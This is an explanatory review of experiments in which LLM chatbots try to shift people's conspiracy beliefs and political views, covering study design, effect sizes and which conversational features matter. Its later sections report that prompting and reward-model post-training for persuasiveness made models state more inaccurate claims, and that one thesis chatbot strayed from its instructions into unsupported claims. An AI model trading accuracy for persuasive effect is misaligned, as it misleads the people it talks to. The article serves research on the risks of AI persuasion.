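# Whether AI Can Persuade People of Claims They Reject, and When That Improves Their Beliefs

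## What counts as persuading someone, and how it is measured

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe or do. The AI is usually a chatbot built on a large language model, a program that learns to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. Psychologists and political scientists study AI persuasion with experiments in which a person has a written conversation with a chatbot instructed to argue for some conclusion. They then check whether the person's opinion has changed. The topics range from tax policy to conspiracy theories, and the most interesting participants are those who disagree with the chatbot's conclusion at the start.

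Suppose a woman is 80% sure that the US government faked the Moon landings. She tells a chatbot why, it answers her reasons over three rounds, and afterwards she puts her confidence at 66%. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports a similar average fall, from 80.5 to 65.9 on a 0–100 scale, among 336 Americans who each discussed a conspiracy theory they believed.

A short exchange of text lowered her confidence by 14 points. Her belief is false, so she is now closer to the truth, though she still thinks the government probably faked the landings. The two numbers don't show how the chatbot lowered her confidence. She could have ended at 66 whether it gave her sound evidence, made up a document, or played on her fear of looking foolish.

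### The terms

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether by good reasons or by other means. Rational persuasion means giving reasons and evidence that the listener can examine and reject. Manipulation means bypassing a person's reasoning or exploiting its weaknesses, and deception means deliberately causing someone to hold a false belief.

Some philosophers reserve the word "persuasion" for the rational kind. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use it for both rational persuasion and manipulation, partly because real conversations mix them. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, also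 use the broad sense, with experiments in mind, because a persuader told to change someone's opinion will probably use whatever works, and a selective but accurate set of facts may not fit clearly into either category. Philosophers dispute where manipulation begins, but the experiments mostly measure persuasion in the broad sense.

The word "deliberately" is hard to apply to a chatbot because researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs or intentions. Jones and Bergen describe two ways to avoid this problem. One is to ignore intention and count any output that leaves people with false beliefs as deception, which doesn't distinguish a chatbot's accidental errors from its lies. The other is to judge by behaviour, so that a system deceives strategically if it can produce true statements but produces false ones when its instructions or rewards favour them. In many persuasion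 experiments this is less of a problem, because a person wrote the instructions and the intention is fairly clear from them.

### Where the listener starts

A listener may reject a claim, be unsure of it, or have no settled view on it. Studies often combine these groups, and headlines nearly always do.

*Just the Facts*, by Costello and colleagues, tested a chatbot on people who rejected what it argued. It analysed only participants who rated their own conspiracy theory at 50 or higher, and the average starting rating was about 81. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) instead asked each participant for a theory they were uncertain about, and the average starting rating in their first study was 55. They wanted to compare arguing for a conspiracy theory with arguing against one. Committed believers and committed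 sceptics differ psychologically in many ways, so testing each argument on a different group would have made the comparison less reliable. Their results therefore describe people who were uncertain. A chatbot that can raise someone's rating from 55 to 69 may be unable to persuade someone who starts at 5.

Having no view is harder to detect, because the scale has no option for it. Someone who has weighed the evidence and found it balanced will choose 50, but someone who has never thought about the matter may choose 50 too. Researchers sometimes combine the two on purpose. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment, includes a five-point question about trust in which "not sure" counts as a 3, the midpoint. If a person has no view, their first rating may be little better than a guess, and the conversation then forms an opinion rather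 than overturning one.

Political experiments tend to include people who oppose a position, people who are undecided, and people who already agree and have little room to move. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used 707 British political issues, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used ten policy stances. Their average effects pool all three groups. The 2026 paper also reports that 48% of those who began against the stance and talked to an AI ended up supporting it. Unlike the pooled average, this figure is evidence about changing minds in the ordinary sense, but it measures agreement with a policy rather than confidence that a factual statement is true.

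### The standard experiment

Most of the evidence comes from one basic design. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, applied it to conspiracy theories, and it runs like this:

1. The participant states a belief. In the conspiracy studies people describe, in their own words, a theory they find convincing and their grounds for it, and a language model condenses this into a short statement. In the policy studies the researchers supply the statement.
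2. The participant rates the statement from 0 to 100. On the conspiracy scale 0 means "definitely false", 50 "uncertain" and 100 "definitely true".
3. A computer assigns the participant at random to a persuasive conversation or to a control conversation, a chat on an unrelated topic. The control topics in *Just the Facts* were cats versus dogs, firefighters, and the American medical system. The researchers used three so that the result would not hang on the oddities of one.
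4. The conversation takes place. In the 2024 experiments it lasted 8.4 minutes on average; in the 2026 policy experiments the median was 14 minutes.
5. The participant rates the same statement again.

Since chance alone decides who gets which conversation, the two groups should be alike, on average, in everything else. Any change that would have happened without persuasion should show up in the control group too, and the researchers can subtract it. With invented numbers:

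| Group | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive conversation | 82 | 68 | −14 |
| Control conversation | 82 | 79 | −3 |

The effect of persuasion is −14 − (−3) = −11 points. Looking only at the top row would overstate the chatbot's effect by three points. The two starting averages almost always differ somewhat by chance, so researchers usually fit a statistical model that compares the final ratings of people with similar first ratings. In the real study behind the opening example, the control group's average rating fell by 1.4 points and the net effect was about 13 points.

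Some experiments have no control group. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues left one out of their study of uncertain participants because earlier control groups had barely changed their beliefs. That is reasonable, but it means their figures are raw changes, which are not directly comparable to net effects measured against a control group.

A control group's ratings change mostly because of regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high or low measurement to be followed by a more ordinary one. People asked how sure they are of something on two different days give somewhat different answers. A study that admits only ratings of 50 and above will include some people whose usual answer is 45 but who felt surer that day, and exclude some whose usual answer is 55 but who felt less sure. At the second rating, the people who had felt surer than usual drift back down, which lowers the group's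 average even though nobody has argued with them.

Ratings can change without any persuasion, and they may change more when the gap between them is longer. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), control participants with high first ratings showed no reliable change over five minutes, but their ratings had fallen significantly by a follow-up about two weeks later. Although these comparisons involved only a few dozen people, they show why a claim about lasting persuasion needs a control group at the follow-up as well as on the first day.

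Even with a control conversation, politeness could account for part of the difference, because the participants a chatbot tried to persuade have just learned which answer it was arguing for, and those who chatted about cats have not. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues reply that some of the effect was still there months later, which is hard to explain by politeness. In one experiment, they also measured behaviour directly by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to charity.

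The rating procedure may also overstate how much people's beliefs change. In conspiracy studies, participants explain their evidence before they first rate the theory, and the statement they rate often includes that evidence. A participant who later concedes that one photograph proves nothing may lower her rating while believing in the plot as much as before. In *Just the Facts*, the researchers tried taking the first rating before participants gave their evidence, and separately tried leaving the evidence out of the statement. Neither change detectably shrank the effect. But the comparisons could reliably detect only a difference of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the whole effect, so they could have missed a modest distortion.

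Screening determines whose beliefs are measured. In the second study in *Just the Facts*, 2,082 people entered and 903 remained for analysis. The others had used phones, described no conspiracy theory, rated their theory below 50, or left the sample for another reason. According to Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the journal *Science* alerted readers that the 2024 paper and its analysis code had applied the screening rules inconsistently, and that a coding error had added extraneous rows to the public dataset. The researchers told the journal that the corrected results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. In the corrected archive that Costello, Pennycook and Rand deposited in September 2026, the main analyses cover 2,044 believers instead of the original 2,190, and the reduction in belief is still about 20%.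 The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, for *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments. The errors therefore give little reason to doubt the main finding.

### Reading the numbers

That "20%" is easy to misread as percentage points. A percentage point is one step on the 0–100 scale, so a fall from 80 to 66 is 14 percentage points, or 17.5% of the starting level (14 ÷ 80). In the first of the 2024 experiments, belief fell by 21% of its starting level among people who argued with the chatbot, while the net effect was 16.8 points. Both figures are correct, but press reports tend to use the larger one.

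Shifts measured in points can be compared directly only when studies use the same scale. The eight-week field experiment asked about universal basic income on a scale of 1 to 5, where one point is a quarter of the range. To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide the shift by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely the answers spread. A shift of half an SD is meant to represent roughly the same amount of change on any scale.

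The size of a standardised effect depends on which standard deviation (SD) the change in belief is divided by. In the first study of *Just the Facts*, belief fell by 10.9 points among people who had the standard conversation. Their ratings had an SD of 15.6 before the conversation, when the entry rule confined everyone to the upper half of the scale, and 24.6 afterwards. Dividing by the first SD gives an effect of 0.70, and dividing by the second gives 0.44. *Just the Facts* used the average of the two SDs and reported 0.54. In the other 2026 conspiracy study, the uncertain participants all started near the middle of the scale, so their first ratings varied little, and a rise of 13.6 points was reported as 1.19 SD. That shift was a quarter larger than the first in points but more than twice as large in SDs, so a large standardised effect may just mean that participants gave similar ratings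 at the start.

Researchers also count the people who cross the midpoint of the scale, from thinking a claim more likely true than false to thinking the opposite, because neither unit shows whether anyone changed sides. Suppose ten people all start at 80 and their average falls by 14 points. Each of them may have fallen to 66, in which case nobody crossed the midpoint, or two may have fallen to 10 and abandoned the belief while the other eight didn't move.

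In the second study of *Just the Facts*, 324 people started above the midpoint of the belief scale and had the full persuasive conversation. Of these, 75 (23%) ended below the midpoint, compared with 1.5% in the control group. The rest finished at or above it. When the average person starts at 80, even a large average shift leaves the average well above the midpoint of 50.

Counting how many people cross the midpoint ignores how far each person moves, so someone who goes from 52 to 48 counts as persuaded while someone who goes from 95 to 55 does not. The count is most useful alongside the average change and the starting level, and a report that gives only one of the three deserves some suspicion.

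### Why anyone expected the number to be near zero

Until recently, many psychologists would have predicted that someone who believes the Moon landing was faked would barely change their mind, because they saw conspiracy beliefs as a standard example of resistance to evidence. In 2024, Costello and colleagues challenged the view that these beliefs resist evidence because they meet psychological needs, such as the need for control over one's surroundings, certainty, security, or feeling unusual. On this view, the beliefs can also tie a person to a group, and people who depend on a belief in these ways have a motive to ignore facts against it, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. Another version holds that people profess some of these beliefs to signal loyalty, without trying to work out whether they are true.

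Conspiracy theories also give believers a way to explain away contrary evidence. If the plotters are powerful enough, a cover-up would explain the missing evidence, and an official denial would be another lie. On this account, better facts would not change a believer's mind unless her needs or loyalties changed first.

Pessimism about changing people's minds was based on data as well as theory. *Just the Facts* describes reviews that pooled many earlier experiments and found that correcting conspiracy theories and related misinformation does work, but the effects are typically modest and often shrink or vanish among highly committed believers.

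Those corrections may instead have failed because most were generic, while people believe the same theory for different reasons. Two people who think the moon landings were a hoax may rely on quite different photographs, witnesses and supposed anomalies, and a leaflet that rebuts the theory in general may address none of them. A committed believer also often knows far more of this material than the sceptic arguing with them. Costello and colleagues proposed in 2024 that the counterevidence had been too thin and too poorly aimed, and they could test this with a chatbot that had broad knowledge and could answer each person's own reasons. If needs and identity sustain the belief, it should weaken hardly more in people who talk to the chatbot than in the control group, especially among those who call the belief central to how they see the world. If the problem was the quality of the arguments,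 the belief should weaken in those people too.

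## How far people move on beliefs they hold firmly

Costello and colleagues (2024) found an average fall of about 20%, far more than we would expect if conspiracy theories rested mainly on needs and identity. Their chatbot used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) reprints its one-paragraph system prompt, the standing instructions it received before each conversation. The prompt gave the model the participant's theory and rating, and asked it to persuade the person to stop believing the theory, let them reflect on their own reasoning, and use simple language. The participant's written reasons served as the opening message. With these instructions, the model produced about 1.4 million words of argument.

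The effects in the two 2024 experiments were 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations. Costello and colleagues found that the effect remained two months later, held for a wide range of conspiracy theories, and occurred even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs. The two-month result makes it unlikely that participants were just being polite.

Later experiments extended the result. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, also tested unfounded beliefs that involve no conspiracy, and found that debunking worked even when participants thought the AI was human. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, report that these dialogues weakened beliefs that have been central to anti-Jewish prejudice for centuries.

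The most detailed recent evidence comes from the two experiments in *Just the Facts*. In the second, which used the newer model GPT-5.2, belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9, as already described, about 13 points more than in the control group. In the first, which used GPT-4, belief fell less, from 80.5 to 69.6, and 16.5% of believers crossed the midpoint, compared with 23% in the second. The two experiments also recruited and screened people differently, so comparing them doesn't establish that the better model caused the larger fall.

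### Who moves

An average fall of 13 points could come entirely from people who cared little about their theory. To check this, Costello and colleagues asked participants beforehand how important the theory was to their understanding of the world, and how many of the people close to them had said they agreed with it. The table shows the second experiment's results relative to the control group.

| Participants | Net fall in belief (points) |
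|---|---|
| Everyone who had the standard conversation | 13.1 |
| Theory less important to them | 14.7 |
| Theory very or extremely important to them | 9.8 |
| Nearly everyone close to them agrees with it | 7.3 |

People who called their theory very or extremely important moved about a third less than the others. That gap could be chance, since by one statistical measure the data were about four times as likely if importance made no difference as if it did. But in the first experiment, the 320 people who gave their theory this much importance, and whose chatbot was free to use evidence, also moved less. They lowered their ratings by 8.0 points, which is less than the average in any of the seven versions of the conversation they were drawn from. Importance probably weakens the effect somewhat, though a fall of 8 to 10 points is hard to reconcile with the view that such people can't respond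 to evidence.

Ratings also fell at every level of initial belief, including among the most confident fifth of participants.

The result for friends and family is less certain. The effect is an estimated 6.5 points smaller for people whose friends all share the theory than for people whose friends all reject it, but the plausible range runs from 19 points smaller, which is more than the whole effect, to 6 points larger. The 229 people in the most like-minded circles still moved by 7.3 points. A larger experiment would be needed to tell whether their friends made them move less than others.

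Trust in AI has a clearer influence. Across three pooled experiments with 2,594 people, the effect grew by about 2 points for each step up a seven-point scale of trust in "new AI technologies like ChatGPT". People one standard deviation below the average in trust still moved by 10.7 points. Distrust therefore reduces the effect without removing it, at least among people who have agreed to a study that might involve AI.

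More open-minded people also moved further. In data from the first 2024 experiment, belief fell about 3.7 points more for each standard deviation of open-mindedness, meaning a stated willingness to revise beliefs in light of evidence. People one standard deviation below average still moved by 12.2 points. The researchers measured open-mindedness about 12 days after the conversation, so some people may have described themselves as more open-minded because they had just changed their minds. But participants who had argued with the chatbot scored no higher on open-mindedness than the control group.

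People who reported hearing many counterarguments to their theory, or discussing it with people who disagreed, moved about as much as everyone else, even though the chatbot probably had less new information for them. Those who had found earlier counterarguments weak moved somewhat less.

These comparisons all call for some caution because the researchers made them after seeing the data and tried many. In the second experiment, women moved 8.3 points more than men, a statistically significant difference, but it did not appear in any of the other three experiments. The finding about people who had heard weak counterarguments comes from a single experiment and could easily fail to replicate too.

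### When there is little evidence to offer

Most famous conspiracy theories are old. Investigators have had decades to write reports on the Kennedy assassination, and language models have learned from those reports. A four-day-old theory should be much harder for a chatbot to argue against, because nobody has refuted it yet.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that tested this. The first began three days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. The public knew almost nothing about the gunman, who had left no manifesto, and within a week half of Americans had heard that the event was staged. The second began six days after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, when somewhat more was known. All participants (472 in the first experiment and 1,042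 in the second) held some conspiratorial view of the event. A third group in each experiment read a list of the known facts instead of having a conversation.

People who argued with the chatbot lowered their belief in their own theory more than people who chatted about something else, by 7.0 points after the Trump shooting and 7.5 after Kirk's death. Both drops are about half the effect in the second experiment of *Just the Facts*. The list of facts lowered belief by little more than a point. Republicans and Democrats did not reliably differ in how far they moved.

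The chatbot had little evidence to offer in the Trump conversations, so the share of its sentences that gave facts and reasoning was 9.7 percentage points lower than in conversations about older theories. It more often urged caution while little was known, asked open questions, and recommended credible sources. People could therefore lower their ratings without accepting a rival account. This seems to be roughly what happened, since the Trump conversations did not detectably raise trust in the official explanation, which barely existed yet. After Kirk's death, when officials had more to say, trust in their explanation rose by 5.1 points compared with the control group. Three days after a shooting, moving from "it was a plot" to "I don't know yet" is probably the right change, even though it is smaller than moving to "it wasn't a plot".

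Participants also held these theories less firmly. Their conspiracy ratings averaged in the mid-60s across the researchers' measures, compared with about 80 in *Just the Facts*, so the smaller effect doesn't show how much the chatbot could weaken belief in a new theory that someone held with great confidence.

Costello and colleagues also tested whether the conversations made people less likely to suspect conspiracies behind later events. When police found a second gunman on Trump's property two months later, people who had talked with the debunking chatbot had about half the odds of saying that the truth about it would stay hidden from most people. In the Kirk follow-up, about a month later, the conversations had made no detectable difference to beliefs about a new event, a shooting and arson attack at a church in Michigan. Participants did score 3.3 points lower on conspiracy beliefs in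 general, but that result only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it is weak evidence.

### Voters and policies

A well-informed chatbot arguing against a conspiracy theory has an unusual advantage because most of the evidence supports its case. Choosing a president involves loyalties and values as well as facts, and most voters have already heard a great deal about the candidates.

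Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, had chatbots argue for candidates in the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. The effects were several times those of typical political advertisements, according to Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*. But advertisements move people so little that this comparison makes the effects sound larger than they are. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* likens a shift of 0.05 points on a five-point scale to the effect of campaign advertisements on how favourably people see a candidate.

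According to the reports of the experts who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, an early version of the study found shifts of 2 to 3 points on a 0–100 scale in the American presidential experiment, which had over 2,000 participants. About a third of the shift remained more than a month later.

This average also pools people who already agreed with the chatbot and people who opposed it, and only the opponents' results show whether AI can change a mind that is made up. According to the referees' summaries, the chatbots did move supporters of the opposing candidate. But one referee objected that a committed voter who slips from 100 to 98 has moved very little, and asked Lin and colleagues to count the people who changed sides. That count matters because a committed Trump supporter who feels two points warmer towards Kamala Harris will still vote for Trump.

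A cleaner test is to argue against what each person already thinks. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion*, one group had a single, openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The chatbot opposed each participant's earlier view, or took a random side if they had none. Opinion moved by 0.36 standard deviations (SD), about half a point on a five-point scale. People who had supported the policy moved more (0.42 SD) than people who had opposed it (0.22 SD). The effect also seemed somewhat smaller among people with stronger initial views, but that finding depended on the choice of statistical model.

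The half-point shift on basic income is about 12% of the five-point scale's range, several times the 2 to 3% that American voters moved on their candidates. The studies differ in many ways, but the researchers chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm views on it, whereas many have firm views on Donald Trump. For political opinions, at least, how far people move seems to depend a good deal on how settled their views are.

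### The average across trials

Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg (November 2026) maintain the AI Trials Observatory, a running review of randomised trials on how generative AI affects the accuracy of people's beliefs. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* reports the review's estimate that AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 SD across nine trials.

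An effect of 0.45 SD is a little above the 0.37 and 0.38 SD from the two assassination experiments but well below the best-known results. The second experiment of *Just the Facts* found an effect of 0.88 SD, and the 2024 experiments found similar or larger effects. Part of the spread arises because the studies divide by different SDs. Even so, someone planning a trial on a new theory should expect an effect nearer 0.45 SD than 1.

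### People who don't move

An average can also hide how many people a conversation doesn't move at all. In the first experiment of *Just the Facts*, the researchers coded written explanations from 1,058 people whose chatbot had been free to use evidence. Of these, 584 lowered their rating and 474, or 45%, kept it the same or raised it. Since the average fall overall was about 11 points, those who lowered their rating must have done so by around 20 points on average. The typical result is therefore closer to about half of people shifting noticeably than to everyone shifting a bit. Most people who shift also stay on the same side of the midpoint. Even in the second experiment, more than three quarters of those who started above it did not end below it.

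People who don't change their minds give fairly consistent reasons. In *Just the Facts*, they complained that the chatbot's answers were shallow or lacked enough evidence, and some called it biased or untrustworthy. Wardle and colleagues read the transcripts of the 2024 conversations with the chatbot often called DebunkBot and found that resistance played a central part among the people most invested in their theories.

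Some of these participants treated the chatbot as a gullible person. "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker," one told it. Another said it couldn't recognise nuance and believed whatever anyone had written down. This objection has some merit, since a language model does learn from what people have written, and someone who thinks the official record is corrupt has a reason to discount a machine trained on it. Others rejected the chatbot's sources, saying they were less quick to trust the government than it was. Some made versions of the claim that liberals program all AI chatbots. A few got angry, and one said they were sick of talking to "a pile of wires and electrical impulses".

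All these replies allow a person to reject the chatbot's evidence without examining it, as the older theories of conspiracy belief predicted. Those theories may therefore describe some believers well, even though they wrongly predicted the average response. We can't tell from the transcripts whether distrust caused the resistance, because someone who had already decided not to change their mind might also call the chatbot biased. The pooled finding on trust in AI does suggest that distrust plays some part, since the researchers measured trust before the conversations began.

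Wardle and colleagues also worry that a bad argument with a chatbot might strengthen the belief it was supposed to weaken, or make people distrust AI. In *Just the Facts*, average belief fell among both the most confident and the most invested participants, which suggests that the conversations didn't backfire on committed believers as a group. A few people could still have become more convinced, but they would be hard to identify. Some people's ratings also rise after an unrelated chat about cats, so a higher second rating doesn't show that the chatbot caused the increase. Nobody seems to have measured whether the angry participants trusted chatbots less afterwards.

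For a University of Maryland master's thesis, *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT*, Conway (2025) had 15 adults discuss claims of widespread fraud in the 2020 American election over three rounds, while another 10 discussed the best genre of music. The median change was zero in both groups. Conway concludes that brief factual rebuttals rarely shift beliefs tied to identity or moral conviction.

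Fifteen people are too few to support that conclusion. If the belief typically doesn't weaken in 45% of participants, then a random group of 15 would have a median change of zero, or a rise, about one time in three, even if the chatbot worked as well as it did in *Just the Facts*. Conway's chatbot also strayed from its instructions and made unsupported claims. Still, one might expect chatbots to have trouble changing a live partisan belief like election fraud, and a proper trial devoted to it would be useful.

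People who never take part are a harder problem. Participants in *Just the Facts* signed up without knowing that the study concerned conspiracy theories, so believers couldn't avoid it because of its topic. Few left later. In the second experiment, 5.1% of those in the persuasive conversation left before the final rating, compared with 2.4% of the control group. When the researchers counted everyone who left as unmoved, the net effect was still 12.5 points.

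But the participants were people who answer online surveys for money. They were much more likely than other American adults to have a degree (56% against 36%) and less likely to be Christian (45% against 62%). In the first experiment, 1,828 people named nothing that the researchers could classify as a conspiracy theory. Most of them presumably had none to name, but some believers might have kept quiet because they thought the survey was part of the conspiracy. One of the *Nature* referees raised a similar concern about voters, that those willing to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be more open to new arguments than those who aren't.

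The results on trust suggest that people who avoid chatbots would change their beliefs less than the volunteers did, if they could be persuaded to talk to one. A study that pays people to have the conversation cannot measure how many of those who avoid chatbots could be persuaded.

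## What in the conversation changes minds

A few minutes of text weakened beliefs that earlier corrections had barely touched, and researchers have three main explanations for this.

According to the content explanation, people change their minds because of facts and arguments that address their own reasons for a belief. If that's right, a chatbot that can't use evidence should persuade hardly anyone, and it shouldn't matter much who people think they are talking to.

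The source explanation is that people defer to the chatbot because they think it is a neutral machine with no stake in the argument. If so, it should be less persuasive when people learn that it is meant to change their minds, suspect it of bias, or think it is human.

According to the interaction explanation, the effect comes from the conversation itself, because the chatbot is patient, is never contemptuous, and answers each objection as it comes up. If so, replacing the conversation with a single message or turning it into a contest should remove much of the effect.

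All three could be partly true, but they make different predictions about what happens when researchers take something away.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

In the first experiment of *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues had conspiracy believers chat with GPT-4 for three rounds and changed one feature of the conversation for each group.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
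|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Chatbot had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Chatbot had instructions to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants knew the chatbot would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Participants expected a debate | 11.9 |
| Chatbot had instructions not to use evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version differed reliably from the standard one. Even its 3.8 points may slightly overstate the persuasion, because this experiment had no control group.

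The no-evidence chatbot still had to make clear that it rejected the theory. Because it couldn't give evidence, it used stories, analogies and appeals to feelings. In 91% of conversations, its opening message included a request to think about the people caught up in the events, such as the victims and first responders of 9/11. Of the participants who began above the midpoint, 5.7% ended below it, compared with 16.5% in the standard conversation.

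The chatbot that didn't use evidence had little effect, even though it was about as warm as the standard chatbot. The researchers measured warmth by having another language model rate the opening messages for rapport, such as validating the participant and finding common ground. The chatbot instructed to inform scored far lower on rapport than the other two but was not measurably less persuasive than the standard one. This is strong evidence against the idea that people change their minds because a chatbot is nice to them.

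Participants whose ratings fell mostly credited the chatbot's facts and logic, and far fewer mentioned its expertise or trustworthiness. People aren't always good judges of why they changed their minds, but here their explanations match the experiment's results.

Still, the "no evidence" instruction removed specific facts, citations and reasoning together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. It also produced an odd conversation partner that insisted people were wrong without giving a reason, so a good human storyteller might do better than 3.8 points.

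The second experiment tested how much the back-and-forth contributes. Some participants read a single message from GPT-5.2 that answered the reasons they had given, with no chance to reply. Their belief fell by 10.3 points more than the control group's, compared with 13.1 for the full conversation. The single message therefore had about 79% of the full conversation's effect, with a plausible range from 58% to 101%.

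The experiments could have missed modest differences. The first could reliably detect only a loss of more than half of the effect, and the second a loss of about a third. People who knew that the chatbot wanted to persuade them changed their beliefs about a sixth less than the standard group, either by chance or because disclosure made the chatbot less persuasive. The experiments do show that no feature except the evidence was necessary for a large effect. For each of the other versions, Costello and colleagues estimated a probability of at least 97% that it kept at least half of the standard effect.

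In every version, the chatbot could see the participant's own reasons and tailor its replies to them, which may be essential. In the two assassination experiments, a generic list of facts changed minds far less than a chatbot did. The list lacked both tailoring and conversation, so this comparison alone can't show which mattered. But if a single tailored message has most of the effect of a conversation, and a generic list has almost none, the facts probably have to address the person's own reasons.

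### Facts in political argument

Whether Britain should build more housing or admit fewer immigrants depends partly on values, and many political scientists have doubted that facts do much to change people's minds about such questions.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion* is the largest test of what in a conversation changes minds. Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 language models, which argued for a stance on one of 707 political issues. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers varied the model's size, its post-training (further training, after a model has learned from text, that shapes how it behaves), the information it had about the listener, and the strategy in its prompt.

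| Change | Gain in persuasive effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| Post-training for persuasion, on two open models | 2.3 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one | 3.5 |
| Information about the listener | 0.4 |
| A prompt to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |

The average version shifted people's views by 9.4 points. Post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and prompting by up to 27%.

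The successful kind of post-training used a separate reward model to predict how persuasive a reply would be. The researchers trained it on 56,283 earlier conversations, using data on how much each person had changed their view. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one the reward model ranked highest. The researchers also trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, but this did not reliably make them more persuasive.

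Reward models affect who can build a persuasive AI. Adding one raised a small open Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o, and models of that size can run on a laptop. The big commercial systems gained much less, 0.6 points on average.

Model size mattered less than many people had feared. Among models that the researchers post-trained identically, larger ones were more persuasive, but size had no reliable relationship with persuasiveness among commercial models, which each company post-trained in its own way. The newer version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, while GPT-4.5, probably a much larger model, moved them by 10.5. The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, so the 3.5-point difference between them most likely comes from changes OpenAI made in post-training.

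Personal information made the models only slightly more persuasive, which may also surprise anyone who remembers the alarm about political microtargeting, the practice of fitting messages to individual voters. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models the listener's opening rating and reasons, and in some versions their age, gender, party and ideology as well. No method added more than a point. This can be consistent with the importance of tailoring in the conspiracy studies, because a chatbot without this information can still respond to what the listener says. People's reasons for a political view are probably also more widely shared than their reasons for believing in a conspiracy, since most opponents of a tax rise have similar objections.

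### Counting the claims

The prompts provide the most direct evidence on the three explanations. Each model received one of eight strategies, including a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Models moved people by 8.3 points with the basic prompt and by 10.6 points when told to supply facts and evidence, the largest effect of any strategy. Two strategies did worse than the basic prompt: moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing, in which a canvasser listens without judgment and swaps personal stories. Researchers who study human persuaders regard both highly, so language models may just be bad at them.

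Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the factual claims in each conversation that someone could check against evidence. Strategies that produced more of these claims also persuaded more, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than 10 with the other prompts. Across all experimental conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

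The researchers randomly assigned the prompts but not the number of claims, so the evidence that the number of claims affects persuasion is weaker than it looks. A prompt that asks for facts may also change a model's tone or its choice of arguments.

The short-reply version in *Just the Facts* gives a reason to doubt that more claims make a chatbot more persuasive. Its chatbot made 17.7 claims per conversation instead of 26.2. At 0.3 points per claim, its effect should have been about 2.5 points smaller. It was slightly larger, with a plausible range from 1.5 points smaller to 6.9 points larger. The 0.3 figure may not apply here, because the topics and participants were different. But Costello and colleagues suggest that the right counterevidence may matter more than the amount. For example, if one fact about the flag on the Moon answers someone's main reason for doubting the landings, nine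 more may add little.

A second reason comes from tests of newer models. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the same information prompt to four models that argued with Americans about the minimum wage and about college tuition for illegal immigrants. Overall, it did no better than a plain instruction to persuade. With GPT-4.1 it did clearly worse, raising the share of people who took the model's side by 12.7 percentage points, compared with 17.1 for the plain instruction. Perhaps newer models argue from facts without being prompted to, which would explain why the prompt no longer helps, but not why it made GPT-4.1 less persuasive.

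So the information prompt's advantage doesn't always hold. The broader finding that facts matter is better supported, because the experiment that removed them is also evidence for it.

### Persuasive claims that aren't true

The "facts" here are claims that could be checked, whether or not they were true. Hackenburg and colleagues checked all 466,769 of them using a language model with web search, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81% of the claims as accurate, meaning above 50 on a 0–100 scale.

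The changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. With the information prompt, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The newer version was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older, less persuasive one. Using the reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by about 2 points. Imitating successful conversations raised their accuracy by about 5 points but did not make them more persuasive.

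The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive settings. Such a chatbot would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among those who initially disagreed. It would make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, about four times the average. Of those claims, 30% would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

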